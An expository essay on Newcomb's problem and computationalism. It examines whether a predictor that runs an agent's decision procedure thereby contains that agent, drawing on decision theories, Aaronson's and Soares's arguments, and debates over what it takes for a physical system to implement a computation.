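# Computationalism and whether an agent exists wherever its decision procedure is run

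## The claim to be judged and the ideas behind it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the usual version, a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

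One natural suggestion is that a predictor this good works through your reasoning before you do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write that the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. This remark about forecasting also has implications for who exists if we add computationalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right kind of computations, whether in neurons or silicon chips. If your mind is a matter of which computations run, and the predictor runs them, then the predictor may contain someone who faces two boxes and believes she is you. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that you could not be sure you aren't that person. The general claim is that an agent exists wherever its decision procedure runs, and several arguments about how to choose rely on it.

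### One box or two

The possible winnings are these:

| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be if you learned that you had done them. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the rule as a sum over possible states of the world, Σ P(s | a) · V(a, s), where P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that you do act a, and V(a, s) is what the act is worth to you in that state. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours taking one box. Causal decision theory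 (CDT) ranks acts by their causal effects, so it replaces P(s | a) with the probability that s would hold if you did a. Your act cannot affect what is already in the box. If q is your degree of belief that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, so CDT favours taking both whatever q is.

People still disagree about this. *Scientific American* ran the problem in 1973, and Nozick read the letters that readers sent in. Of the first 148, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both, according to the count he gave Gardner in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the expected values and noticed that the predictor need only be right with probability 0.5005 for one box to come out ahead. Newcomb himself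 would have taken one box, according to Benford (2010), a physicist who wrote papers with him.

Nozick was on the other side. He imagined a man who knows that either S or T is his father, but not which. S died young of an inherited disease, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. T had neither the disease nor the tendency. The man would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but he plays baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice can't change who his father is, only what he should believe about it. If the contents of the opaque box relate to your choice as the gene relates to his, you should take both boxes.

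A one-boxer therefore needs to explain how a predictor differs from a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what the agent will do, while a gene does not. They compare the agent and the predictor's model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, which must agree on any sum because it has only one right answer. Under their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were settling what both you and the predictor's model will decide.

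This is a much weaker kind of sameness than the claim about who exists requires. No one supposes that a calculator in Chile contains the calculator in Norway, or that either contains a person. Yudkowsky and Soares even grant that Newcomb's predictor "is not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent", and holds only an accurate mental representation of it. Inferring a second person from matching answers requires a theory of what minds are and, before that, clarity about what it means for a physical thing to carry out a computation.

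### What it is to carry out a computation

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs every input with one output but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. For example, one function pairs a string of 0s and 1s with "odd" if it contains an odd number of 1s and with "even" otherwise. An algorithm is an explicit procedure for finding the output, with steps so simple that a machine could carry out each one (Block and Rey 1998, *Mind, computational theories of*). Many algorithms compute the odd-or-even function. You could count the 1s, divide by two and look at the remainder. Or you could start with a coin heads up and turn it over each time you meet a 1. A program is an algorithm written in a notation that a particular machine can follow.

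The same distinction applies to agents. An agent's decision function maps its situation (its beliefs, goals and observations) to its choice, and its decision procedure is the series of steps it takes to reach that choice. Two agents can share a function but follow different procedures, just as the person who counts and the person who turns the coin always get the same answer by different methods.

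The coin method is an example of a finite automaton, the simplest kind of abstract machine. One specifies such a machine by listing its internal states, its inputs and its outputs, together with a table that gives, for each state and input, the next state and the output:

| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | "even" |
| Even | 1 | Odd | "odd" |
| Odd | 0 | Odd | "odd" |
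| Odd | 1 | Even | "even" |

The table is an abstract mathematical object, and the mathematical theory of computation doesn't explain what it takes for a physical system to run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* treats this as a separate problem, the problem of implementation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a causal answer. On his account, a physical system implements an automaton when its internal states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the automaton's so that every line of the table is true of the system. A line is true of the system if, whenever the system is in a state and receives an input that match the left half of the line, this reliably causes it to enter a state and produce an output that match the right half.

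A lamp with a push-button passes this test. Once a second you either press the button (input 1) or leave it alone (input 0). A latch inside is open or closed, the lamp is dark or lit, and each press flips the latch. All four lines hold, even if nobody touches the button, because the definition covers what the lamp would do as well as what it does.

Suppose a second lamp is wired to a tally counter with two number wheels that roll over from 99 to 00, and the lamp lights whenever the last digit is odd. From outside, you could not tell the two devices apart. Under Chalmers's definition, the counter also runs the odd-or-even automaton, since its fifty even totals can all map to "Even" and its fifty odd totals to "Odd". But the counter runs a hundred-state automaton too, which the lamp with one latch cannot do. For anything as intricate as a mind, Chalmers requires a closer match, in which the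 formal state is a list of components and each component corresponds to a separate part of the physical system. The counter's two wheels could satisfy such a description.

So the claim that "the predictor runs the same computation as you" has very little content until someone specifies the computation. It also presupposes that there is a fact about which computations a thing runs. Some philosophers use triviality arguments to deny this, meaning they argue that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation.

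### Minds as computations

Alan Turing gave the standard analysis of computation in 1936. A Turing machine is an automaton with an unlimited memory, usually pictured as a tape of cells, and a processor that works on one cell at a time. A finite table determines, from the processor's present state and the symbol in the cell, what the processor writes or erases, where it moves and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such a machine could replicate any procedure over symbols that a person could follow by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports that later writers have almost universally agreed. Turing also proved that some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can mimic any other Turing machine when given a coded copy of its table. An ordinary computer can do the same until it runs out of memory.

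The idea of a double inside the predictor depends on universality. If your deliberation is a computation of Turing's kind, the predictor can carry it out without a brain like yours, as long as it has your machine table, a description of your situation, and enough memory and time.

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam built a theory of mental states, machine functionalism, on this foundation. It identifies mental states with states in a machine table, although the tables he had in mind give only probabilities for the next state and the output. On this view, a state is pain because of its place in a pattern of sensory inputs, behaviour and other states. Its physical makeup does not matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) observes, the same program can run on different sorts of hardware.

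The main argument for this view is multiple realisability, which Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, uses against the rival theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory is true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in the same such state whenever they are in pain. Any extraterrestrial that can feel pain must be capable of that state too, and no creature incapable of pain can have it. The theory also fails as a general account of the mind if even one other mental state, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists, but not certain. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes separately, so evolution might conceivably have produced the same chemistry of pain everywhere. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, reports that critics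 still doubt whether different physical systems share kinds of mental state, and that this doubt extends to computationalism.

If Putnam is right about the octopus, no one material is necessary for pain, but it doesn't follow, as people sometimes assume, that the right organisation would produce pain in every material. Parts of Putnam's own hypothesis are also hard to reconcile with a mind inside a predictor. He assumes that a description of an organism specifies the physical make-up of its sense organs and motor organs, leaving only the states in between abstract, and he thinks it natural to require sensors for bodily damage. A simulated chooser has no such organs, unless simulated ones count. He also stipulates that no organism capable of feeling pain divides into parts that each have the right organisation on their own, a condition meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as one sufferer.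 Read strictly, this condition means that a predictor who can feel pain cannot contain a double who also has the organisation for it. These points don't refute the idea of the double, but they do mean that it goes beyond what the founding paper of machine functionalism proposed.

Machine functionalism soon faced objections to its account of thought. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1972 that a machine table has finitely many states, whereas the number of different thoughts a person could have seems unlimited. They added that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that a list of unstructured states doesn't explain why these abilities go together. In response, Fodor proposed that thinking is computation over mental representations, symbols that combine into larger ones much as words combine into sentences. A finite set of symbols and rules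 can then produce an unlimited number of thoughts, and the thoughts about John and Mary share their parts.

Fodor's slogan was that there is no computation without representation. If he is right, a predictor whose internal states followed the pattern of your deliberation would be carrying out your deliberation only if those states also represented what your thoughts represent, including the boxes and dollars. On Chalmers's account, the pattern of causes is enough. Two computationalists could therefore disagree about whether the same predictor computes what you compute.

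Computationalism is now a family of such views, some based on Turing's kind of machine and others on networks of simple neuron-like units. Colombo describes it as the main paradigm of cognitive science. He also lists critics who deny that any computation could account for consciousness, and others who think computationalism is the wrong approach to minds that belong to living, metabolising bodies.

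Chalmers distinguishes two theses. Computational explanation is the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour, and most of the theory's success bears on this thesis. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, and the case of the double in the predictor depends on it. A cognitive scientist can accept the first and reject the second, just as a meteorologist can explain a storm with a computer model without thinking that the model is a storm. Chalmers replies to this kind of comparison using the example of digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but that is not what makes its activity digestion, since a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. He argues that minds are different, because a system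 has a mind in virtue of its pattern of causal organisation, and a computation specifies exactly that kind of pattern.

That reply relies mainly on the premise that minds depend on organisation alone. The record of computational models in psychology does little to support this premise. A model that predicted every human response to the millisecond would be a great success for computational explanation, but it would not settle whether a machine running it had any experiences.

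### Three claims in one

When someone argues from the double in the predictor to a choice of boxes, the argument makes three separate claims:

1. The predictor runs your decision procedure.
2. Running it makes you exist inside the predictor, or at any rate makes some subject exist there, a subject being someone with experiences.
3. This should change what you choose.

The sections that follow test them in that order. Any of them can fail while the others stand.

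The predictor in Newcomb's problem need not run your decision procedure. Nozick suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before predicting their choices. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) suggests a genie, a supercomputer that can scan your mind, or God. A predictor with brain measurements might use them in a simulation, which predicts your choice by running your decision procedure step by step on your situation. It might equally use them in a formula that links some feature of the scan to a preference for taking one box. A predictor who had only read your published defence of taking both boxes could forecast your choice very well without simulating you.

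Even if the predictor runs your decision procedure, it may not bring anyone into being, because a decision procedure can be far smaller than a mind. If yours is the rule "take whatever leaves me $1,000 better off in either case", a clerk with a pencil can run it in a few seconds, and few people would say that the clerk had created someone. If the procedure includes your whole mental life, there is a much better case that running it creates a subject, but that subject might still be someone other than you. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, discuss a prisoner and her perfect psychological twin, who reason alike in separate rooms, and count them as two people, each with her own winnings.

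An evidential decision theorist takes one box because doing so would be good news, whether or not she has a double. A follower of FDT takes one box because the same function determines both the forecast and the choice, which could be true even if the predictor worked on scratch paper. The double's existence makes the most difference to a causal decision theorist. She takes both boxes because she is sure that her act comes too late to affect the forecast. If she might be the simulation that the predictor is about to base the forecast on, she can no longer be sure of that.

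## Deciding what has to be running: a whole person or a decision procedure

To check whether a predictor runs your decision procedure, we first have to decide how much of you the procedure includes. Aaronson thinks it includes all of you, because a predictor that can reliably forecast your choice of boxes must be able to forecast everything else about you. Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks a much smaller part is enough, and that you share this part with many other people. Aaronson's view makes it easier to believe that the predictor contains someone, while Soares's makes it easier to believe that ordinary predictors run your procedure.

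### Aaronson's argument

Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a post on his blog, was looking for a way to take one box without believing that choices affect the past. His argument has four steps:

1. "You" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour.
2. You can make your choice of boxes depend on anything about you, including any memory.
3. So whoever can reliably predict that choice can predict everything else about you.
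4. So the predictor has something that suffices to predict your behaviour, and by the definition in step 1 that thing is a copy of you.

From there he argues that you can't know whether you are the original or the copy, and that you should therefore take one box.

Aaronson illustrates the second step with a daydream. You stand in front of the boxes, and the smug predictor reminds you of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told you off for hiding candy bars under the bed. To test how well the predictor can follow your thoughts, you count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". There are 27, which is odd, and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, so you open one box. To foresee this choice by following your reasons, a predictor had to know about Andrew and that you would think of him at that moment.

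Aaronson calls the problem of predicting such a choice "you-complete". He borrowed the term from computational complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. When Aaronson presented the argument in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student objected that a machine able to simulate one person could presumably simulate another, and would then be both of them. Aaronson answered that the simulation has to create a copy of you but may also create many other things. In that case the problem is "you-hard", meaning at least as hard as predicting you.

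The fourth step is true by definition, which makes it weaker than it looks. Aaronson supports the definition by saying that a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He is right, because multiplication is a function and any method that gives the right products computes it. But if correct output is all that matters, a formula that reliably gave your choices would also be you, even if nothing in it resembled your thinking. To worry that you might be the copy, you must suppose that someone inside the predictor is thinking your thoughts.

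The statistician Radford Neal reached the same idea independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) and stated this premise openly. He argues that the only plausible way to predict people accurately is to measure their brains and simulate them, and that the simulation creates another conscious being if you accept a functionalist view of consciousness. His version therefore separates a claim about prediction from a claim about minds, which Aaronson's definition combines, so someone could dispute either one on its own.

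### How much the predictor needs to know

Readers objected to the second and third steps the afternoon Aaronson published the post. A commenter called Wolfgang pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which box you pick, not your inner feelings, and that this might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on your feelings or childhood memories if you wanted to, so anyone who can predict the choice can predict those too. He compared this to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given Turing machine will ever stop. If you could solve it, you could also find out whether a machine will ever enter a particular state, by modifying the machine to stop if and only if it enters that state and then determining whether the modified machine stops.

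This works because a solution to the halting problem has to cover every machine, including the rebuilt one. Similarly, a predictor that had to be right about every possible version of you, including versions who decide by counting the letters in a summer camp counsellor's name, would need to be able to find out anything about you. But Newcomb's predictor only has to be right about the choice you actually make. If you work out the expected values and act on them, it can ignore your memories of summer camp. Even a predictor that could reconstruct your whole mind contains a copy of you only if it actually does so.

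Another commenter, "cheshire cat", doubted that people can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience, since their computing power is limited. For example, you can't count the letters in a name you can't recall, even if a scan of your brain could recover it. The commenter thought Aaronson had described one way a predictor could be powerful enough to justify taking one box, but hadn't shown that a predictor has to be that powerful.

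In his reply, Aaronson narrowed his claim to say that the predictor need only be powerful enough to forecast your choice and, as a consequence, anything else about you or your surroundings to which the choice might be sensitive. He concluded that it must create a second copy of you, if only for the moment in which you choose. That copy could be much smaller than a copy of your whole life. As cheshire cat replied, such a predictor could foresee that you will eat quark spaetzle tonight without being able to predict whether your lifetime total of research papers will be odd or even. How much the predictor must copy depends on what "might" covers. It would have to include your whole past if "might" covers everything that could conceivably sway you, but may include very little if the word covers only what has a real chance of doing so.

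Wolfgang later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew it and accepted it. Aaronson answered with a joke, but I think Wolfgang's point is a serious objection to the third step, because the better your reasons for a choice, the less a predictor needs to know about you to foresee it.

The lecture version also contains evidence against the third step. Aaronson agreed with a student that a limited set of data would probably predict people very well most of the time. He had once written a simple program that asked people to type "f" or "d" repeatedly and guessed which key they would press next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, though nobody supposes that it contained a copy of the typist. Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked, but one student held it to 50%. A single choice of boxes may be harder to predict,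 because a program would have no earlier keystrokes to learn from. But 70% accuracy would be ample for Newcomb's problem, since the expected value under EDT would be $700,000 for taking one box and $301,000 for taking both.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor of this modest kind, which works in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians and is right 80% of the time. It might sort people into categories using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, then forecast each person's choice from how others in the category have chosen. Neal thinks a predictor needs to simulate thoughts only if it is to be almost perfect, say 99.99% accurate. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, and no set of categories will capture that. So Aaronson's argument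 is strongest for a nearly perfect predictor of changeable people.

How detailed a model of you the predictor needs also depends on the stakes. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. You choose by counting letters, or by spinning around with your eyes closed and grabbing a box, and the predictor is right every time. It would need an extremely detailed model of you to do this. But you have little reason to choose by counting letters when a real million dollars is at stake, and Carlsmith argues that what matters is the predictor's accuracy under the real incentives. A predictor might achieve that by looking at your genes, or by observing many people who are a lot like you.

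### The person and the procedure

Carlsmith's main example is a pair of identical, deterministic AI systems in distant rooms, each with a whiteboard. They receive the same inputs, so whatever one draws, the other draws too. Carlsmith concludes that each system in some sense controls what the other does. In notes he sent Carlsmith on the essay, Soares argued that if two copies are identical and have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you. On his view, "you" refers to both copies, and your hand moves in two places.

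For a copy of you to draw the same thing as you, it must duplicate your entire mind, because what you draw depends on your tastes, your memories and your recent train of thought. Many other decisions depend on much less. Soares illustrates this with Omicron, the imaginary little sister of Omega, which is what decision theorists often call the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Omicron can't work out what you will draw, but can easily work out whether you will take one box. Soares thinks Omicron could well contain your procedure for simple problems about money, but not you and all your memories. He describes himself as a whole person wrapped around such a procedure, and says the box is full because of the procedure, not because of him.

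He compares this to arithmetic. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and place a bet based on the answer. Later, someone else uses a different calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, and one of the steps is dividing by 7. It would be strange to say that the longer calculation caused your bet, even though it includes the calculation you relied on.

Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his full self. If a squid-person ten light years away ran his decision procedure, it would still feel to him as if he were controlling something else. Soares answered with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters choose separately between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. If he and Carlsmith played it, both would recognise the game, calculate and reason about the other player in the same way, and make the same choice, without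 either controlling the other. But if each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would probably differ, because Carlsmith's would depend on details of him that Soares lacks.

Carlsmith found the example useful, but he could still imagine feeling that he controlled a good predictor of himself, which would hunt hare if he did. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was about the best way to talk. Soares granted that you do control a predictor that looks at you and copies your answer, and that the dispute might come down to how one defines "you". The dispute about control does seem largely verbal, since both men expect the hunters to behave the same way. Whether the squid-person is Carlsmith is a more substantial question. Carlsmith thinks of the squid-person as something other than himself even while he feels that he controls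 it, which counts against the double in the predictor being the person it predicts.

Soares also made a concession that helps Aaronson. His own procedure for Newcomb's problem is simple and settled, but much more of a person is involved in the decision if she is still wavering between theories and her choice depends on her personality and the arguments she has just heard. Soares accepts that for her, "their decision algorithm" and "them" are much closer in meaning. The size of a procedure can therefore vary between people, and it can grow from one day to the next for the same person if she starts thinking about summer camp, for example, when she decides.

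It is also unclear where a procedure ends and its input begins. The last step in Aaronson's daydream is to determine whether a number of letters is odd, which a machine with two states can do. The names are the only personal part, and you could count them as part of the procedure or as data it works on. The theory of computation permits both, since a universal Turing machine takes another machine's entire table as data. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Carlsmith's essay, asked anyone who identifies with an algorithm which algorithm they are and what is running it.

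### One choice at three grains

Suppose Maria faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. She works out the expected values as EDT directs and takes one box. Five other systems also arrive at "one box":

- a survey rule, which predicts from Maria's age and education that she will take one box
- Tom, who takes one box on a hunch
- a clerk, who carries out Maria's calculation in pencil without knowing what it is for
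- Leila, who faces boxes of her own, does the same calculation and acts on it
- a detailed simulation of Maria, including her memories and her opinion of predictors

Whether each system contains Maria depends on how finely we compare it with her:

| System | Contains Maria if the same choice is enough | Contains Maria if the same procedure is enough | Contains Maria if it takes the same whole mind |
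|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rule | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Clerk's calculation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leila | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detailed simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first standard fails as an account of who exists. By that standard, all 89 of the *Scientific American* readers who favoured one box in 1973 would contain Maria. *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025), a proposal about the foundations of quantum mechanics, adopts a stricter standard. It defines an agent's identity by its policy, the mapping from the agent's states to its actions, and treats copies that share a policy as the same agent. Tom and Leila would not count as Maria under this definition if they chose differently from her about anything else. But a system that matched all of Maria's actions would count as her, even if it reached them by completely different steps.

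The second standard's consequences are almost as hard to accept. If sharing a decision procedure made Leila the same person as Maria, everyone who ever did this calculation and acted on it would be one person, including any readers in 1973 who used the same numbers. Maria would also stop being that person when she changed her mind about decision theory. FDT doesn't require any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask which output of "this decision procedure" would lead to the best outcome, and the agent can take Leila's choice into account without assuming that Leila is Maria.

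Arguments about the double are misleading when they switch between requiring only Maria's decision procedure to be running and requiring the whole person. It is easy to believe that a good predictor carries out something like Maria's short calculation, and a computationalist can readily accept that a detailed simulation of Maria would be someone who thought she was Maria. But Maria has reason to suspect that she is inside the predictor only if it runs something close to her whole mind. The short calculation isn't enough, because nothing in the clerk's pencil marks could wonder whether it was the real Maria.

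How close it must be is partly an empirical question. Aaronson asks whether the information needed to predict a person lies entirely in large-scale features of the brain, such as synapse strengths, which someone could in principle copy, or partly in quantum states, which no one can copy if they are unknown. Neal suspects that, for some people, a conscious simulation very similar to them could still have a significant chance of choosing differently. The survey rule might therefore predict Maria's choices well without containing anyone, even if a simulation containing someone very like her predicted them badly.

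Even an exact match leaves it unclear how many people there are. Neal asks whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, would be two conscious beings or one. If you say two, he asks whether one computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also produces two. In an online discussion, *Scott Aaronson on free will* (2013), Aaronson raised the similar case of a computer that runs your mind three times in parallel and takes the majority result. He said he had no idea what being simulated this way would be like, and suggested that it might not be like anything. Soares's notes imply that exact duplicates are one "you" in several places until they observe something different. By that count, Maria and a perfect simulation of her would be one person as long as their experiences matched, even if only one of them could ever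 spend the money.

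## Testing whether a physical system runs a computation

A predictor can contain a simulated Maria only if there is a fact about whether its hardware runs the simulation. Putnam, who had founded machine functionalism in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that such facts don't distinguish a predictor from an ordinary rock, because the rock runs every simulation that a predictor could. If he was right, every rock also contains a simulated Maria, and Maria has no particular reason to single out the one in the predictor. Much of the philosophy of computation since then has tried to explain what a computer has that a rock lacks.

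### The simple mapping account

The simple mapping account is the most permissive view of what it takes to run a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Putnam's early papers. On this account, a physical system runs a computation if there is some way to match its physical states to the computation's states so that the transitions agree. Unlike Chalmers's definition, it doesn't require that each physical state reliably cause the next.

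The encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we match T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock has run a computation that flips a digit at every step and produces 0101.

The account has attractions, even though it looks like cheating. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, favours it because it adds no assumptions to the mathematics of computation and doesn't depend on what material does the computing. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that whether a matching exists doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. A theory meant to explain minds by computation needs this objectivity, since it can't presuppose a mind that interprets the computer.

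### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's proof appears in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets it out in detail. Putnam takes an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. He then considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. At every moment the rock has a total state, meaning its physical make-up in perfect detail. Gravity and radiation from natural clocks keep affecting it, so it is never in the same total state twice.
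2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. No total state recurs, so these sets don't overlap.
3. Define a new physical state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7. Define another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6.
4. Match a to A and b to B. The rock has gone through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so it has run the automaton for seven steps.

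Nothing in this procedure depends on the choice of automaton. With a different grouping, the same rock runs a traffic light during the same seven minutes:

| Interval starts at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

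Finer intervals allow longer runs. Depending on the grouping, the run is a deliberation of Maria's that ends with her taking one box or two.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a real state of the rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Sprevak adds that accepted physical states, such as the rock's total thermal energy, also group together many unconnected arrangements of particles.

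The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 with much less argument. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* quotes his remark that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program", an early word processor. Searle's reason was that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. Sprevak notes that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, so there are many patterns, but Searle did not show that any of them has the program's structure.

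The philosopher Jack Copeland later worked out how to construct the match. Someone records the contents of a real computer's registers, its small internal memory stores, while it runs WordStar. They then pick out parts of the wall and label their successive states with the successive entries in the record. Copeland thought that spelling this out showed why the match is misleading. The computer did all the computing, someone attached the labels afterwards, and the labels apply only to the period of the recording. They also don't show what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key.

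### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers's reply to Putnam also requires, as his definition of implementation does, that each line of an automaton's table correctly describe both what the system does and what it would do in other circumstances. He calls such a line a strong conditional. The rock fails this test in two ways.

One failure concerns the transitions the rock actually made. Putnam argued that being in state a did cause the rock to enter state b, since a being with unlimited mathematical ability could calculate the change using the laws of nature and the conditions at the rock's surface throughout the following minute. Chalmers objects to using those surface conditions, because under slightly different ones the rock might have ended up in neither a nor b.

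Putnam's construction also fails to account for transitions that never happened. If the automaton's table has another line on which C leads to D, the construction cannot support that line because it matches nothing to C. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 survey of objections to machine consciousness, illustrates the problem with multiplication. A device that gives 9 for 3 × 3 on one occasion has multiplied only if it would also have given the right product for other numbers. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have questioned whether facts about what a system would have done can affect what it experiences, but Chalmers needs those facts only to determine what it computes.

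At this point many people thought that Putnam's argument was finished. Chalmers himself then showed that it wasn't, at least for automata without inputs. All the rock needs is a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a fixed series of states, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a scratch mark. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. The matching is then:

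| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the system runs through A and B, and had the dial been at 2, the system would have run through C and D. The clock is reliable, so a disturbance such as a breeze doesn't change the sequence. Every strong conditional therefore holds, and adding dial positions extends the method to larger automata. Sprevak points out that putting a wristwatch inside almost any object gives it a clock and a dial.

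Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are unsuitable for describing a mind, because their states follow a fixed sequence, whereas a person's next state depends on what happens to her. Once the automaton has inputs, the wristwatch no longer counts as running the computation. Its hands move the same way whatever you say to it, so it can't go into one state if Maria hears that the predictor is reliable and another if she hears that it isn't.

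Putnam had conceded that a rock can't run an automaton whose inputs and outputs must be of a definite physical kind. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs, whatever goes on inside. Chalmers shows that this holds, even with strong conditionals, if the system has a dial and an input memory. An input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a paper roll that keeps a mark for each input. You match each possible record on the roll to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs.

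Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it is given, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Strangely, the first machine counts as running the prime test if it is given a dial and a paper roll to record its inputs. With the same additions, a device that always prints "one box" would count as running any deliberation that always ends in "one box". The difference between a decision function and a decision procedure would then hardly matter. Putnam concluded more generally that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers draws the more limited conclusion that any two people who behave alike would be mentally alike if each carried a video camera and a dial.

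### What separate parts add

Chalmers's remedy is the closer match that he requires for minds, in which each component of the formal state has a separate physical part, which he takes to be a separate region of space. He calls an automaton whose states have components a combinatorial state automaton. Each component's next value can depend on the input and on the present values of all the components. The strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

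Requiring each component of a computational state to have its own physical part greatly reduces the number of systems that can count as running a given automaton. Consider devices made of three switches, each of which can be up or down, with no inputs. Each device has 2³ = 8 states, and a table gives the next state for each of them, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible tables. Now take one automaton with eight states. If its states are unstructured, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match a device's states to them. If each state is a list of three two-valued components and each component needs its own switch, there are only 3! × 2³ = 48 ways, because there are six ways to pair switches with components and two ways to read each switch. So at most 48 of the 16.8 million tables, or about one in 350,000, can count as running this automaton. With ten switches, the requirement reduces the number of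 matchings from a number with 2,640 digits to about 3.7 billion. The reduction would be far greater for an automaton that described a brain, which would have billions of components.

A paper roll in every part could defeat this requirement too, but only if each part recorded the previous values of all the parts, since its next value may depend on any of them. With three parts, each record would have to triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start. Chalmers calculates that for anything as complex as a brain, the system would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He admits that his definition still counts such a system as running the computation, and that it probably shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

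This rules out the ordinary rock, as long as we know what counts as a separate part. In the example with switches, the parts were given in advance. Sprevak's most important objection is that Chalmers has no satisfactory way to identify separate parts in general.

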